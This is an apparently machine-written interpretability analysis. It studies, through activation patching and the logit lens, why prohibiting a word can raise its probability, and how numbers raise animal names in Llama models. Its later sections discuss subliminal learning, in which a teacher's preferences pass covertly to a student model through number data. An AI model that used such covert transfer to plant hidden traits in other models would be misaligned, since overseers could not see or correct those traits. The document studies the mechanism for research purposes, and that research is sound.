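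The result for failures at layer 27 is determined in the same way. Its negative sign means that the instruction raised the word's probability on average in this sample, although only 27.2% of all failures showed a rise. The sample differs from the full set of failures because it draws equally from the five ranges of baseline probability, whereas 438 of the 624 failures (70%) had a baseline probability of at least 0.8. If the baseline is below 0.2, the probability almost has to rise for the word to become the top answer and count as a failure.

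An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose patching changes the probability in failures by −0.40, −0.30, −0.15, 0 and +0.20 in the five ranges, from lowest to highest pressure. The equal-weight average is −0.13. If the top range counts for 70% and the others split the rest equally, the average is about +0.08. The negative average describes a sample with many low-pressure failures, and patching may well raise the probability in a typical failure.

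The results for layers 20 to 25 are more useful because the architecture doesn't determine them. In failures, replacing the state after layer 24 had about as large an effect as replacing it at the end, so whatever raised the word's probability had apparently reached the answer position by then. In successes, replacing the state after layer 25 brought back at most 0.07 of the 0.38, and replacing it after layer 26 brought back 0.24. Layers 26 and 27 could evidently lower the word's probability again even when starting from a baseline state, presumably because their heads could still read the instruction at earlier positions.

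So the rise may come before most of the suppression. But the evidence for this order is weaker than it looks, because these results, like the lens readings, are measured in probabilities. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would show whether suppression really comes that late.

The opposite signs are also partly due to selecting prompts by outcome, since failures start with a high $P_1$ and successes with a low one. A patch that moved $P_1$ to 0.4 on every prompt, regardless of the information it carried, would lower $P_1$ for a failure that started at 0.6 and raise it for a success that started at 0.1. One remedy is to classify prompts using one wording of the instruction and patch them using another. A control with unrelated donor prompts would also help.

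### Which heads carry the word?

Rana also replaced the attention output of one layer at a time. This changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the effect. Heads in several layers could still produce it together. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Wang and colleagues needed 35 components, 28 of them attention heads, to match the full suppression of a forbidden answer. The most important head accounted for only about 12% of the total change in log-odds.

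Heads in the same layer can also cancel out. If one head adds 2 to the forbidden word's logit and another subtracts 2, replacing both at once shows no net effect. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) switched off more than 1,000 heads one at a time after an instruction not to mention a word. They classified 26.7% as raising the forbidden word's probability and 29.7% as lowering it.

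Neighbouring layers may also have opposite effects. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in a few layers around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model did worse on negated prompts, but blocking it around layer 17 improved its answers.

### The remaining candidates

Copying remains a plausible explanation. Contextual entrainment raised a random word's logit by 4.33 on average in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the prohibition did nothing and the other logits stayed the same, an increase of that size would raise a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.80, which is more than enough for a low-pressure failure. But the experiments on Qwen do not isolate copying, and naming a word can also lower its probability. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat, when forbidden to say the irrelevant word "floor", named California as the Golden Gate Bridge's state with a probability of 96.3%. Describing the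 assistant as "from California" cut this to 17.7%, because the added word also activated the suppressing heads.

A task state also remains plausible, since the model has to represent the prohibition somehow. It would explain why the forbidden word's probability usually falls, and a weak one would explain why it sometimes falls too little.

The association between "largest planet" and "Jupiter" is present with or without the instruction, so it explains why "Jupiter" is already likely but not why the instruction would make it more likely. Association could also play a role if the instruction acts as a hint, because people seldom forbid a word that has nothing to do with the question. Forbidding "Jupiter" before an unrelated question would help separate this effect from copying. Copying should still raise the probability of "Jupiter" there, whereas a hint should have much less effect.

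Similar output vectors are the least useful candidate explanation here. The cue and the target are the same word, so its probability can rise without any effect from a similar token.

### Separating naming from forbidding

One of Rana's prompts names the word and forbids it, and the other does neither, so comparing them can't separate the effect of naming from the effect of forbidding. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word and asked for a story. To separate the two effects, they also gave five of the models the word without asking for secrecy. No story contained the literal word, so strong models can obey an instruction to keep a word secret when many other words will do. However, "Your word is 'Paris'" would be a poor control for a one-word question, because a model could interpret it as an instruction to answer "Paris".

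A better next experiment would use four prompts of matched length:

| | Names "Paris" | Names "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Mention only | "This message contains the word 'Paris'." | "This message contains the word 'Rome'." |
| Prohibition | "Do not use the word 'Paris'." | "Do not use the word 'Rome'." |

Let $M_P$, $M_R$, $F_P$ and $F_R$ be the logit of "Paris" minus that of a third city, such as "Lyon", after the two mentions and the two prohibitions. Then

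$$\text{naming} = M_P - M_R, \qquad \text{forbidding} = (F_P - F_R) - (M_P - M_R)$$

If naming "Paris" adds 3 and $F_P - F_R$ is −2, forbidding it contributes −5. Comparing with a prompt that has no instruction might show only the net fall and miss the rise of 3. Using Llama-2-7b-chat, Wang and colleagues made a comparison equivalent to the lower row. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one, so the prohibition far outweighed any increase from naming the word.

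The same prompts would make good donors for patching. One could replace each head's output at the answer position in the "Paris" prohibition with its output from the "Rome" prohibition, starting with layers 18 to 27. Replacing a head that copies "Paris" should lower the "Paris" logit, and replacing a suppressor should raise it. Heads that raise "Paris" in both rows of the table are candidates for copying, while those that act only in the lower row are more likely to carry the prohibition. The experiment should cover all prompts, not only those chosen by outcome, and patch promising heads both separately and together.

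Attention patterns could help shorten the list of heads, but they can't replace the patches. In Gemma-3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found a head that normally attends to words such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid". Adding "not" cut that attention from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful prompts, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% in failed ones. When they removed what the selected heads read from those words in failed prompts, the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the changes that negation made to selected feed-forward neurons reduced that rate to 58.6%.

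## Worked case: numbers that raise animal names

A number can make an animal's name more likely even though the two words have nothing obvious in common, unlike in the prohibition, where "Paris" is both the cue and the target. Zur and colleagues proposed that similar output vectors link the number and the animal. Velmurugan studied such prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured the four possible meanings of this link separately.

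### The prompts

The system prompt begins "You love [number]. You think about [number] all the time." It continues with a statement that the number is the model's favourite and an instruction to let this love show in its answers. The user asks for the model's favourite animal, and the reply already starts with "My favorite animal is the", so the answer position is the final "the". The reverse test uses the same sentences with an animal in place of the number and measures the probability of each number.

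Velmurugan used 18 animals, including the owl, the octopus and the sea turtle, and all 1,110 strings of one to three digits. Each string is a single token in Llama models, so any two number prompts have the same length, which makes them well suited to patching.

The number appears three times in each system prompt. Patching its state at one mention would leave two others for later heads to attend to, so we could conclude little from a weak effect. Ordinary induction is an unlikely route. In the system prompt, "the" comes before "time" and "number", so an induction head at the answer position should favour those words over "087".

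Because the design has no neutral prompt, it can show that "owl" is more likely with one number than with another, but not that either number raises the probability of "owl" above its usual level.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | 8B | 70B | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two prompting directions | 0.109 | 0.085 | −0.024 (−0.056 to +0.009) |
| Output-vector similarity against animal scores | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
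| Layer readout, averaged over depth | 0.259 | 0.269 | +0.010 (−0.028 to +0.045) |
| Donor control, averaged over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 | +0.286 (+0.272 to +0.300) |

The first row correlates the probability of each number after a prompt about loving owls with the probability of "owl" after a prompt about loving that number. This correlation is calculated across the 1,110 numbers for each animal, then averaged over animals. The second row correlates the probability of "owl" with the cosine between the output vectors of "owl" and the number.

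For the third row, Velmurugan applied the logit lens at the answer position after every layer. The table gives the correlation across number prompts between the animal's score at a layer and its final score, averaged over all layers. The fourth row comes from activation patching.

Patching used only 256 of the numbers, all with three digits. When Velmurugan restricted the second and third measurements to the same 256, similarity still predicted less in the larger model, and the change in the readout was still indistinguishable from zero.

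### How the regression measures control

Velmurugan grouped the 256 numbers into 128 pairs, used each number once as donor and once as recipient, and patched the state at the answer position. The score for "owl" was its logit minus the average logit of the other 17 animals, which cancels any change shared by all the animals. In the corrected regression described earlier, $\beta$ measures how closely the patched score follows the donor's original score, and $\gamma$ measures how closely it still follows the recipient's. The table gives the average coefficients at the five depths.

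| Relative depth | 8B, $\beta$ | 8B, $\gamma$ | 70B, $\beta$ | 70B, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 0.97 | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

To see what the half-depth coefficients mean, suppose the donor's number gives "owl" a score of 2, the recipient's number gives it −1, and the regression's constant term is zero. The predicted scores after the patch are

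$$\text{8B: } 0.038 \times 2 + 0.943 \times (-1) = -0.87$$

$$\text{70B: } 0.773 \times 2 + 0.189 \times (-1) = 1.36$$

The patch moves the score by 0.13 out of a possible 3 (about 4%) in the smaller model and by 2.36 (79%) in the larger one. By halfway through the 70B model, most of the information that distinguishes one number from another for this question has reached the answer position.

### How much depends on the five depths

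The overall figures, 0.254 for the 8B model and 0.540 for the 70B model, come from joining the measured values of $\beta$ with straight lines and averaging. In the 70B model, $\beta$ rises from 0.007 at layer 20 to 0.773 at layer 40, with no measurements in between. If $\beta$ never decreases with depth, the true average must lie between 0.16 and 0.35 in the 8B model and between 0.42 and 0.66 in the 70B model. These ranges do not overlap, so under that assumption the 70B model has the higher average even if $\beta$ does not follow straight lines between the measured layers.

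It is less clear whether the larger model works differently, because "earlier" here means earlier as a share of the network's layers. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. $\beta$ passes 0.5 between layers 16 and 24 in the 8B model and between layers 20 and 40 in the 70B model, so both could cross at layer 22. A mechanism that needed the same number of layers in each model would finish at a much smaller fraction of the larger model's depth.

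Velmurugan also compares the models with exactly eight layers left to run, and makes no claim about absolute layers. At that point, donor control is 0.592 in the 8B model (layer 24) and 0.948 in the 70B model (layer 72). A mechanism that finished at the same absolute layer in both models would also give this result, because layer 72 is much later than layer 24. Patching the 70B model at every layer from 20 to 40 would show whether this is the case.

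### Similar output vectors are not the whole account

If the similarity of two output vectors determined how much a number raises an animal's probability, the correlation between similarity and animal scores should be close to 1. A correlation of 0.188 corresponds to about 3.5% of the variation in animal scores, and 0.108 to about 1.2%. In the 70B model, even this weak correlation is not very specific to the animal, since an animal's scores correlated on average at 0.062 with the similarities of the other 17 animals, more than half the 0.108 for its own.

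The low correlations do not rule out spillover. Spillover also depends on how much the prompt raises the number's own logit. If that rise varies a lot between numbers, cosine similarity alone will predict the animal scores poorly, even if spillover causes every increase in them. Velmurugan also averaged the output vectors of an animal's tokens but scored only its first token, which could weaken the correlation for names with several tokens. A fairer test would measure the rise in each number's own logit, calculate the spillover it should cause, and correlate that with the change in the animal's logit.

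For 14 of the 18 animals, similarity was less predictive in the larger model, while donor control was greater. Velmurugan cites these opposite trends as evidence against a pure similarity account. They are weaker evidence than the low correlations, because donor control averaged over depth mainly measures how early the number's effect arrives, and a pure similarity account implies nothing about that timing.

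The two prompting directions also agree only weakly. Zur and colleagues picked the numbers that became most probable after a prompt about an animal. If both scores are roughly normal, the top-scoring number out of 1,110 is about 3.3 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.109, the expected animal score after that number is only about 0.36 standard deviations above average, which is higher than the score for 64% of numbers. Some pairs have large effects, but this selection method does not find them reliably in Llama.

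*Was it owl a dream* reports a small, one-night experiment on Llama-3.2-1B that supports the same conclusion. It used the logit lens on ten animals and the five numbers supposedly most entangled with each. A prompt about loving an animal raised the animal's logit steadily through the layers, by an average of 0.18 per layer. For the numbers, the average was 0.03 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between pairs. The published logit changes behind those pairs also depended mostly on the animal. For the peacock, nearly all numbers rose by about 9, while for the octopus even the best number fell by 0.06. The top numbers may therefore just be the upper end of a shift that all numbers share.

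The post describes these results as inconclusive. The experiment also relied on the assumption that pairs found in one Llama model would hold in a smaller one. If they did not, a flat line would be unsurprising.

### Control came before readability

The readout barely changed between the models, while donor control more than doubled. The two averages, 0.269 and 0.540, are in different units and can't be compared directly, but the depths are easier to compare. In the 70B model, the readout reached half its final value at a relative depth of 0.738, but the patch had most of its effect by 0.5. For about a quarter of the network, the state largely controlled which animals would gain, although this was not yet clear from the animals' output vectors.

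Two explanations are plausible. The state may already favour an animal, but in a form that later layers have to convert before the output vectors can detect it. Or the state may contain only the number, from which later layers compute the animal. A patch at half depth would give the same $\beta$ either way, because it transfers whatever the state contains.

At the number's positions in the system prompt, the readout was very low, 0.051 in the 8B model and 0.036 in the 70B model. If early feed-forward layers added "owl" to the state at "087", as they add facts to the state at a person's name, one might expect a higher value. But the logit lens misses a lot at early positions, so the low readout is only weak evidence against a stored association.

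### Timing does not identify the mechanism

Patching the whole state shows at which depth the number's influence arrives, but not which heads carried it or what they wrote. In the 8B model, most of the change happens in the eight layers between half and three-quarters depth, which contain 256 heads. In the 70B model, it happens in 20 consecutive layers, which contain 1,280 heads. Feed-forward layers at the answer position may also have transformed the signal.

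The patch also can't test the effects of anything the two prompts share. Both include the statement that the model loves a number. If that statement makes animals in general more likely, or puts the model in a state that favours certain animals, the donor and recipient states will both reflect this and the patch will leave it unchanged. The experiment can therefore show how the effects of different numbers differ, but not whether a task state common to all of them contributes. This limitation matters because Chauhan and Shah found that the effect nearly vanished in a base model with almost the same output vectors.

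All these results come from one pair of Llama models, which differ in more than size. The confidence intervals cover variation among the chosen animals and number pairs, not among models. In two small Qwen models, which split numbers into digits, correct scoring did not recover the positive link.

### Patching did not predict what students learn

Velmurugan also checked whether the measurements predict which preferences pass to a student model in subliminal learning, using training results that Blank and colleagues released for 16 animals. How strongly students acquired each preference had a correlation of 0.111 with donor control, 0.562 with output-vector similarity, and 0.768 with Blank and colleagues' released steering scores. None of Velmurugan's own measurements met the criterion fixed in advance, which corrected for testing several of them.

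These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 16 animals. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.4 to 0.6 for donor control, 0.1 to 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 to 0.9 for steering. The results give no reason to use donor control as a predictor, and they are too imprecise to establish that steering predicts better than similarity does.

Donor control was not an obvious choice for this job. Near the last layer, $\beta$ must approach 1 for every animal, so the average over depth mostly reflects how early $\beta$ rises. An animal whose probability a number raises slightly can have the same donor control as one whose probability it raises a lot. Steering is closer to the outcome because it tests whether adding one vector to the model's states makes the model name the animal.

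The training results are also an unreliable benchmark, because each animal had only one training run. Blank and colleagues trained six students to prefer cats, and the students answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average, with an interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between runs. Training time also matters, since the preference for peacocks did not transfer to a Qwen student after two passes through the data but did after ten. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* found that a preference for entertainment news transferred mainly between two of five small Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds.

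Subliminal learning may be particularly hard to produce in Llama models. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports little of it in Llama-3 models under the standard recipe, but more when the student's system prompt contained 16 extra tokens (random words or emojis) in both training and testing. A ranking of animals under one recipe may therefore not hold under another.

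Similarity may predict transfer better for other kinds of preference. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied students that picked up a teacher's bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the geometry of the output vectors predicted which letter biases transferred most strongly.

### Experiments that would separate the mechanisms

Copying alone raises the probability of the number, so it can raise the animal's probability only if the output vectors for the number and the animal overlap. The task state would be the stated preference. Copying with overlap, association and task state predict different results in four tests.

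| Test | Copying with overlap | Association | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap from the animal's output vector | Rise disappears | Most of the rise remains | Most of the rise remains |
| Write the number in another script | Rise mostly disappears | Rise may remain | Rise should remain |
| Mention the number without "you love" | Rise remains | Rise remains | Rise disappears |
| Ask for the least favourite animal | Animal still gains | Animal still gains | Animal gains nothing or falls |

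The first test takes the least compute, since it needs only the saved final states. It would also help to record the logit of the donor's number in the existing patching runs, where Velmurugan scored only animals. If that logit does not follow the donor, that would be evidence against copying with overlap.

*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, provides some evidence on the second test. It reports a number that raised an animal's probability from 1% to 93%. The same number still raised the probability to 75% when written as a Roman numeral, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai. These forms have different tokens, so copying the original token cannot explain the rise unless the model first converts them back. But the effect persisted only in some cases, and the right control would be other numbers in the same script, because if any Thai numeral raised the animal's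 probability to about 34%, the particular number would not matter.

The third test can use the same four-prompt comparison as the "Paris" case, with two numbers in place of the two cities and "you love" in place of the prohibition. If the score for "owl" differs by 1.5 between the two numbers with "you love" and by 1.2 when the prompts only mention the numbers, the stated preference accounts for only 0.3 of the difference. Results in the opposite direction, from animals to numbers, suggest that a stated preference is not always necessary. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found that animals in an irrelevant list shift a model's choice between 5 and 7, that their effects on the log-odds roughly add up, and that these effects often carry over to other models. Accidental overlaps in one model's vectors would not easily explain that transfer.

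Finding the heads requires smaller patches than Velmurugan's. A good starting point is to replace the keys and values at all three mentions of the number at once, first in the layers where $\beta$ rises and then one head at a time. Replacing the keys and the values separately would then show which carries the effect.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, show how to do this and what can go wrong. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and increased the activation of one neuron just before the answer, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with "1", and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so it could affect the second digit only through stored keys and values. In layer 33, restoring the original output of one head brought back 17, but so did restoring the outputs of the layer's other heads together.

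These two interventions made similar direct contributions to the logits, but their final effects on the log-odds of "7" over "5" differed by 0.119. The gap shrank to 0.0025 when Huang and Liu held the outputs of the later feed-forward layers fixed, which shows that those layers had responded differently to the two interventions. Only one of twelve new wordings qualified for a repeat of this test, so these particular heads may matter for few prompts.

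For the animal prompts, the experimenter should therefore run each head patch twice, once with the outputs of the later feed-forward layers allowed to change and once with them fixed. If the head writes the number and later layers convert it into an animal name, fixing those layers should remove most of the patch's effect on the animal name's probability. If the head itself writes the animal name, most of the effect should remain.
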